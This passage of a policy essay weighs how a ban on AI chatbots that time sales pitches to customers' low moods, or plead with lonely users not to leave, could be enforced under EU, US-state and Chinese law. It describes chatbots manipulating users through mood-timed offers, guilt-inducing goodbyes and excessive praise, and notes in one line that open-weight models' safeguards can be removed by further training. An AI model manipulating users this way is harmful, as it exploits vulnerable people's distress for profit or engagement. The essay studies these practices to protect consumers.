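The rule mentions "signs" instead of inferences so that a company can't escape by never labelling anyone as sad. The sentence about foreseeable results, which resembles part of the EU's ban on nudification systems, covers software that learns the technique by itself. A business that relied on an exception would have to prove that it applied, as Horiuchi suggests for exceptions to a presumptive prohibition. The inspector wouldn't have to prove that the technique affected anyone.

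Therapy needs an exception because treatment often costs money. A therapist who recommends an extra session because a patient is getting worse is using his distress to decide when to urge him to pay for something, but a good therapist would do this. The exception wouldn't cover a wellness app that detects the same distress and offers him a premium subscription. The first exception would still let someone ask a fitness app to talk her into booking a paid class whenever she feels low.

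Of the four cases, the draft rule prohibits only the coat shop's timing. It allows the shop to recommend a windproof coat to a cyclist, and it allows the clinic's argument, because enjoying hill walking isn't a vulnerability. It doesn't affect the moon landings chatbot, which sells nothing, so it would also allow that chatbot to flatter the man when he is too tired to think clearly, which Alegre would want to prohibit. Limiting the rule to selling has this drawback, but it makes the rule easier to defend against objections about free speech and religion.

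The rule wrongly permits the pleading companion, so it does no better than the plain mood test on these four cases. It would apply if the app picked out lonely users and urged them to upgrade, but not if it begged everyone to stay for free. A separate rule could more simply forbid companion apps from answering a goodbye with an appeal to stay. An inspector could check compliance by sending the app scripted goodbyes or reading its logs. Users said goodbye in 12 to 23 percent of conversations across the three sets of chatbot conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined, and more often in longer conversations.

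Some cases would still be hard under the draft rule. Suppose a customer writes that her boiler has broken, she is freezing and she feels miserable, and the chatbot recommends its warmest coat. It could be responding to her misery or to the cold. The inspector could repeat the conversation with a customer whose boiler has also broken but who is cheerful. If the chatbot recommends the same coat just as insistently, the misery made no difference. If it adds a countdown clock only for the miserable customer, the shop has broken the rule.

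## How such a ban would be enforced

Under the draft rule against timing sales pitches to a customer's mood, an inspector would not have to prove that a pitch affected anyone. Someone would still have to notice the technique, obtain evidence of it and impose a penalty large enough to deter companies. All of this is harder when the customer sees only an ordinary discount.

### One complaint, from start to finish

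Suppose an EU country has adopted the draft rule, and the authority that enforces the AI Act there also enforces this rule, with the same powers and fines. The coat shop's customer probably won't complain, because she doesn't know that anything happened. EU law entitles her to ask for the personal data the shop holds about her, which should include any stored mood score. But if the software deleted the score a second after making it, she will receive a transcript and her delivery address but no record of the score.

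People other than the victim therefore need to be able to complain. Under the AI Act, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to the national authority, including a rival shop or an employee of the company that supplies the chatbot. Under the EU's directive on representative actions, approved consumer groups can also ask a court to stop a practice without proving that any consumer lost money or that the trader acted deliberately.

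In this case, members of a consumer group pose as customers, using one script that mentions an awful week and one that doesn't. The chatbot makes its offer far more often when the customer mentions the awful week, and the group sends its transcripts to the authority.

The authority can demand documents and technical data, inspect premises without warning, and buy products under a false identity to take them apart. It asks the shop for the chatbot's instructions, the signals the chatbot receives and a log of every offer. The shop has six employees and rents the chatbot by the month, so it can produce only the instructions, which tell the chatbot to be warm and to close sales. The supplier would have the rest.

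The supplier may not have many records either. The AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk, and a chatbot that sells coats isn't one. A ban on mood timing would therefore need its own record-keeping requirement. Businesses that use high-risk systems must generally keep their logs for at least six months, and the same minimum seems about right here.

The authority also has to prove the breach, and the supplier has a plausible reply to the transcripts. It says the script that mentioned an awful week was one message longer, and the software offers a discount to anyone still there after six messages. The authority therefore repeats the test with a cheerful remark in place of the sad one, so that both scripts are the same length. The difference in discount offers shrinks but remains, which suggests that the extra message explains only part of it.

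At that point the law could require the supplier to explain the remaining gap. EU discrimination law already works like this. Once an employee establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there wasn't any. A supplier that kept no records would probably lose, so suppliers would have a good reason to keep them.

The burden of proof can be shifted only so far, because fines this large resemble criminal penalties and courts presume that defendants are innocent. In *Salabiaku v France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights let states presume some facts against a defendant, but only within reasonable limits that preserve the right to a defence. A presumption based on a properly matched test would probably stay within those limits, but making a shop prove its innocence because of an anonymous tip probably wouldn't.

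If the supplier can't explain the gap, the authority can order it to fix or withdraw the chatbot, generally within 15 working days, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). The authority can also impose a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for practices that Article 5 prohibits, as Jarovsky (2026) explains for the ban on nudification systems in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. For small and medium-sized businesses, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts. A shop with a turnover of €1 million would pay at most €70,000, while a supplier with a turnover of €2 billion could pay €140 million.

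The shop's maximum fine might be too low to deter it. Suppose mood timing earns the shop €20,000 a year, and the authority catches one such shop in 20 each year. If the shop considers only money, the fine would have to exceed €400,000 (20,000 ÷ 0.05) to make the practice unprofitable. If the timing doesn't work, the shop earns nothing from it and almost any fine would deter it, so the rule is easiest to enforce against techniques that don't work. When a technique does work, the authority should act against the supplier, since a single order could change what thousands of shops do.

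Software can learn from sales data to target sad people without having a "mood" setting that the authority could order deleted. The authority would then need to make the supplier retrain the system or delete it. The US Federal Trade Commission set a precedent in 2021 when it made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete the facial recognition models it had built with its users' pictures.

### The AI Act so far

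Real authorities are less prepared than the one in this example. EU governments had until 2 August 2025 to name the bodies that would enforce the AI Act. In March 2026, the official list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 countries, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The rules on enforcing the Article 5 bans began to apply in August 2026, 18 months after the first bans did.

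No authority seems to have brought a public case under the manipulation ban by early December 2026. The Act's first enforcement test is about incidents at AI laboratories, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Four months is too short to conclude that the ban doesn't work, and some companies may have quietly dropped a practice because of it. But nobody knows yet how a regulator or a judge would apply its conditions to a chatbot.

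Hidden influence can also take years to discover. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules that would give the EU's AI Office, which supervises the most widely used models, five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

### Adverts on platforms and in elections

Several laws already restrict influence techniques without requiring proof that they work, but none now in force would stop the coat shop.

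| Rule | What it restricts | Coat shop? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Adverts on online platforms that rely on profiles of minors or on sensitive data | No | In force |
| EU political advertising regulation | Use of personal data to target political adverts online | No | In force |
| Oregon and Washington companion laws | Feigned loneliness and similar tactics aimed at minors | No | From 1 January 2027 |
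| China's rules on human-like AI | Services that keep up an emotional relationship | No | In force |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Manipulative online interfaces | Possibly | Proposal |

The Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from showing people adverts based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as their health, religion or politics. It also forbids adverts based on any profiling when a platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor. A regulator can enforce both bans without asking whether the adverts persuaded anyone.

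Complaints from campaigners have led a company to remove a targeting tool at least once. In February 2024, campaign groups complained that LinkedIn let advertisers target people by the LinkedIn groups they had joined, which could reveal things like their politics or health. The European Commission asked LinkedIn for information, and by June LinkedIn had removed the tool in Europe. The campaigners didn't need to find a victim, because anyone could see the option in LinkedIn's advertising menu. Outsiders can't check for mood timing, where a system times messages to a person's mood, in the same way, because it isn't listed in a menu they can see.

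In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because X broke the Act's rule on interface design by selling blue ticks that suggested it had verified who people were. The Commission didn't have to show that a fake account had cheated anyone.

The coat shop escapes these rules because its website isn't a platform for other people's content. The rules may not fully cover large chatbots either. In August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot on the EU's list of digital services that face closer scrutiny, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). But the limits on profiling apply to platforms that spread information to the public, and it isn't obvious that a chatbot answering one person in private does that.

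The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, comes closer to what Alegre wants. Anyone who uses personal data to target political adverts online must have collected it directly from the person, with their separate, explicit consent to its use for political advertising. The regulation also bans profiling with sensitive data, even with consent.

Google responded by announcing in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political adverts in the EU. Meta followed in July 2025, calling the requirements unworkable. Both had stopped selling political adverts there by the time the rules applied. The regulation would still have let them show the same labelled advert to everyone in a town. Meta's decision also covered adverts on "social issues", so it affected charities that wanted to campaign about housing or the climate, not just political parties.

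Withdrawal on this scale hurts new parties more than established ones. A new party with 300 followers has lost one of the cheapest ways to introduce itself, while a governing party with a million followers can still reach them for free. But leaving was easy for both companies because political adverts were presumably a small part of their revenue. A shop is unlikely to stop selling because a ban prevents it from timing its offers to people's moods.

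A company that faces a vague rule and a large fine may well shut out a whole group of users instead of working out which replies are lawful. This risk is greater for companion chatbots and for any broad ban on personalised persuasion. In November 2025, after several families had sued it, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters, which some parents will think a good result.

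### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a replacement for the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The explanatory memorandum of its *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes new rules on manipulative design, personalisation and addictive products. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to take positions, so the text may change a lot.

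Article 10 would forbid any trader to run an online interface "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). That would cover the coat shop's website, which the Digital Services Act does not cover. Article 10 would also forbid interfaces that are likely to "otherwise materially distort" what consumers do. The word "otherwise" suggests that manipulation counts only if it is also likely to distort behaviour. If so, the inspector would again have to look for an experiment as evidence of that effect.

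The EU proposal's blacklist covers designs that would be unfair in all circumstances, so an enforcer wouldn't have to show that a particular use of them was unfair. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, counts ten of these designs, including fake notifications and repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. She is an adviser at the campaign network EDRi, and she welcomes the list because the general test of unfairness has done little to stop such designs, even where they were probably already illegal.

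The Commission could add to this blacklist without a new law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, support that power and would extend it to the whole list of banned practices, including offline ones. If the power survives, it may be the quickest route to a European ban on mood timing, which the Commission could present as another deceptive design. A company would surely reply that the timing of a shop's messages isn't part of its interface. It could also object that only legislators may decide the essential elements of a prohibition.

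The Commission's impact assessment preferred a broader option that included a ban on personalised adverts that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but the blog points out that the ban is missing from the proposal. Article 12 mostly extends the Digital Services Act's limits on profiling to other traders. Under the article, traders also needn't collect extra data to find out whether someone is a minor, so a company that avoids finding out faces little legal risk.

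The proposal also expands who counts as vulnerable to include people in circumstances "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues find this useful because it recognises that vulnerability can come from a person's situation. Domínguez de Olazábal is much more critical, since even tiredness or loneliness can change how someone responds to pressure. On the natural reading, she is right to worry, because one awful week probably isn't grave enough to qualify, and a seller would argue that it isn't.

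For features that encourage compulsive use, including some AI interactions, the proposal mostly requires companies to provide an off switch. The Commission considered making companies turn these features off by default but decided against it, partly to avoid disrupting their business. A lonely user would therefore have to want her AI companion to stop begging and find the setting that stops it. Fines could reach 6 percent of a company's worldwide turnover where the Commission enforces the law.

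### Companion chatbots in America and China

Oregon and Washington have gone further than the EU in restricting AI companions that plead with users not to leave, at least for children. From 1 January 2027, operators in Oregon must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from simulating loneliness or trying to arouse guilt when a minor wants to leave. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) compares Oregon's law with Washington's, which takes effect the same day. California's earlier law does not limit such tactics.

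The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) has a longer list of eight "manipulative engagement techniques", including excessive praise meant to create attachment, encouraging minors to keep secrets from their parents, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. The operator's duty doesn't depend on whether a child was harmed or stayed online. This is nearly the separate rule on goodbyes that would fill the gap in the draft rule, except that neither state protects adults from these tactics.

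Some banned techniques are much easier to check for than others. An inspector can say goodbye to a chatbot 500 times and count how often it pleads with the user to stay. Deciding when praise becomes excessive is harder, and Gluck notes that the item on discouraging breaks could cover a wide range of ordinary behaviour. In *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, told the state's legislators that a burden of proof is workable only if the requirements are objective and tied to concrete product features. This criticism applies to the item on "excessive praise" much more than to the rule about goodbyes.

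Individuals who sue must still show harm. In Oregon they need a loss of money or property "or other injury", and can then claim at least $1,000 for each violation. If a 15-year-old's AI companion begged her to stay on 30 nights and each plea counted as a separate violation, she could claim at least $30,000, provided she could show some injury. Washington enforces its law through its Consumer Protection Act, which requires private claimants to show an injury to their business or property, so lost sleep would not qualify. The state's attorney general can sue without showing that a child was injured, so in practice the technique ban depends on that office.

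Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, three of which were in force by September 2026 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The requirements they share mostly concern disclosure, children's safety and users in crisis. Courts have had no chance to apply the bans in Oregon and Washington. When Oregon sued OpenAI for $2 billion in November 2026, it alleged that the company had endangered children and misled the public (Baumhardt, 2026, *Oregon sues OpenAI for $2 billion, alleging it endangered children, misled public*). The state will have to prove these claims of harm and deception in the usual way.

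OPB's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) describes technology companies' efforts to write state safety rules that exempt some of their main products. Oregon's law exempts software that operates solely for customer service, regardless of its language abilities. Washington also exempts customer service chatbots, unless they maintain a relationship with the user and are likely to provoke emotions, so a single customer service chat about a coat is exempt in both states.

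The shop would not break China's rules either. In April 2026, five Chinese agencies issued rules for services that simulate a human personality and sustain an emotional relationship, but Just Security reports that these exempt ordinary customer service. Duball reports in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force* that the rules took effect on 15 July and make providers liable if they don't comply. A draft from December 2025 barred providers from making the control of users' psychology a design goal, which a regulator could check without studying users.

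But the five agencies include the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) reports that the stated aims include national security as well as individual rights. A rule against controlling people's minds is worth much less to them if the police can use it to decide what an AI companion may talk about. The rules have been enforced for less than five months, so there is little record to judge.

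### A Spanish ruling and a French crime

In 2018 the Spanish parliament changed the electoral law to let parties collect people's political opinions from websites and other public sources during campaigns. The national ombudsman challenged the change, and in May 2019 Spain's Constitutional Court unanimously struck it down, although nobody had shown that this kind of profiling worked.

The case is a useful model for dealing with hidden influence, because the ombudsman could bring it without finding a voter a party had profiled. The judges objected that parliament hadn't specified the public interest that justified collecting the opinions, or set adequate safeguards for the people concerned, and they didn't ask whether profiling changes votes.

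The ruling is a weaker precedent for Alegre than Shaheed's summary suggests. The court spoke of ideological freedom, but it decided the case on the right to data protection, which can lawfully be limited. A law with a stated purpose and real safeguards might have survived. The judges also removed a permission the state had given to political parties, and didn't order the state to prohibit anything companies do.

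France has a criminal offence that is worded like a ban on techniques. Since May 2024, it has been a crime to put or keep someone in a state of psychological or physical subjection through serious or repeated pressure, or through techniques liable to alter their judgement. The penalty is up to three years in prison and a fine of €375,000, with higher penalties if the offender acts online.

For a conviction, the prosecutor must show both that the techniques were used and that the subjection seriously damaged the person's health or led them to do something seriously harmful to themselves. Unlike the 2001 offence, the new one lets a prosecutor act against those who create the subjection. A companion app that cut a lonely man off from his family until he stopped eating might qualify. But the prosecutor would need to prove intent, and the company could well say that it had designed its software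 only to keep people talking.

### Open models and unplanned influence

The complaint about the coat shop went fairly smoothly because there was a supplier to investigate. If the shop instead downloaded an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, and ran it on its own computer, nobody else would hold any records. An order to withdraw the model wouldn't affect copies people already had, and anyone with modest skills can remove the developer's safeguards through further training.

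The authority could send test customers to a shop and fine it, because a shop has an address and a bank account. A companion app whose anonymous owners operate from abroad would be harder to police, and the authority might have to ask app stores to remove it or payment companies to stop serving it.

The original developer should usually not be held responsible. Nearly any capable model can time pitches to users' low moods when told to, so treating that ability as a breach of the draft rule would in effect ban open-weight models. But the rule should apply to a developer that publishes a model already tuned to maximise sales in chats.

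Influence that nobody designed makes enforcement difficult even when the supplier cooperates. The laws in Oregon and Washington require "reasonable measures", so an operator doesn't break the law merely because its AI companion sends one manipulative reply. Someone still has to decide how many are too many. If a companion answered only 1 percent of goodbyes manipulatively, rather than the 37 percent that De Freitas and colleagues found, its operator would plainly have tried to prevent it. But with a million goodbyes a day, the companion would still send 10,000 such replies.

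A sensible authority would ask for test results before each major update and limit how often a system may use the clearest influence tactics. People who understand the systems would have to do this work regularly, but by March most EU countries had not even supplied a contact point.

### Private conversations

To check whether an AI companion exploits sad users, an inspector would want to read what those users have told it. These logs may contain more of a person's private thinking than a diary does. The right to freedom of thought, as Alegre describes it, includes the freedom not to reveal one's thoughts. A government that read the logs could therefore violate the right it was enforcing, and its aim of protecting users' minds would not justify the violation.

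Courts already order companies to hand over chat records for other reasons. In November 2025 a US judge told OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to newspapers and authors who had sued it over copyright. Few of the users could have expected that. Removing names protects users less in conversations than it would in sales figures, because people mention their jobs, towns and illnesses.

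Requiring companies to store every conversation for possible inspection would also create a privacy risk, because logs are valuable property that could be sold in a bankruptcy. When Character.AI went into bankruptcy, a bipartisan group of states raised concerns about its handling of sensitive consumer information and asked for protections in any sale, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *AG Brown seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*.

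An inspector can avoid most of this by starting with fake customers, so that she reads no real person's conversations. Next she could ask for the log of offers without any text. If she still needs real conversations, a program running on the company's own computers could count manipulative replies and send her only the totals. She should need a judge's permission to read an individual's chat, unless that person has handed it over. The few chats that do become evidence could be handled under a rule like the one in the AI Office's draft procedure, which would let companies see the case file only through outside advisers.

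A badly written record-keeping rule could require a coat shop to keep a list of the nights when each customer was unhappy. To avoid this, the shop's log of offers should record what triggered each offer, such as short messages sent after 11 p.m., but not the customer's name.
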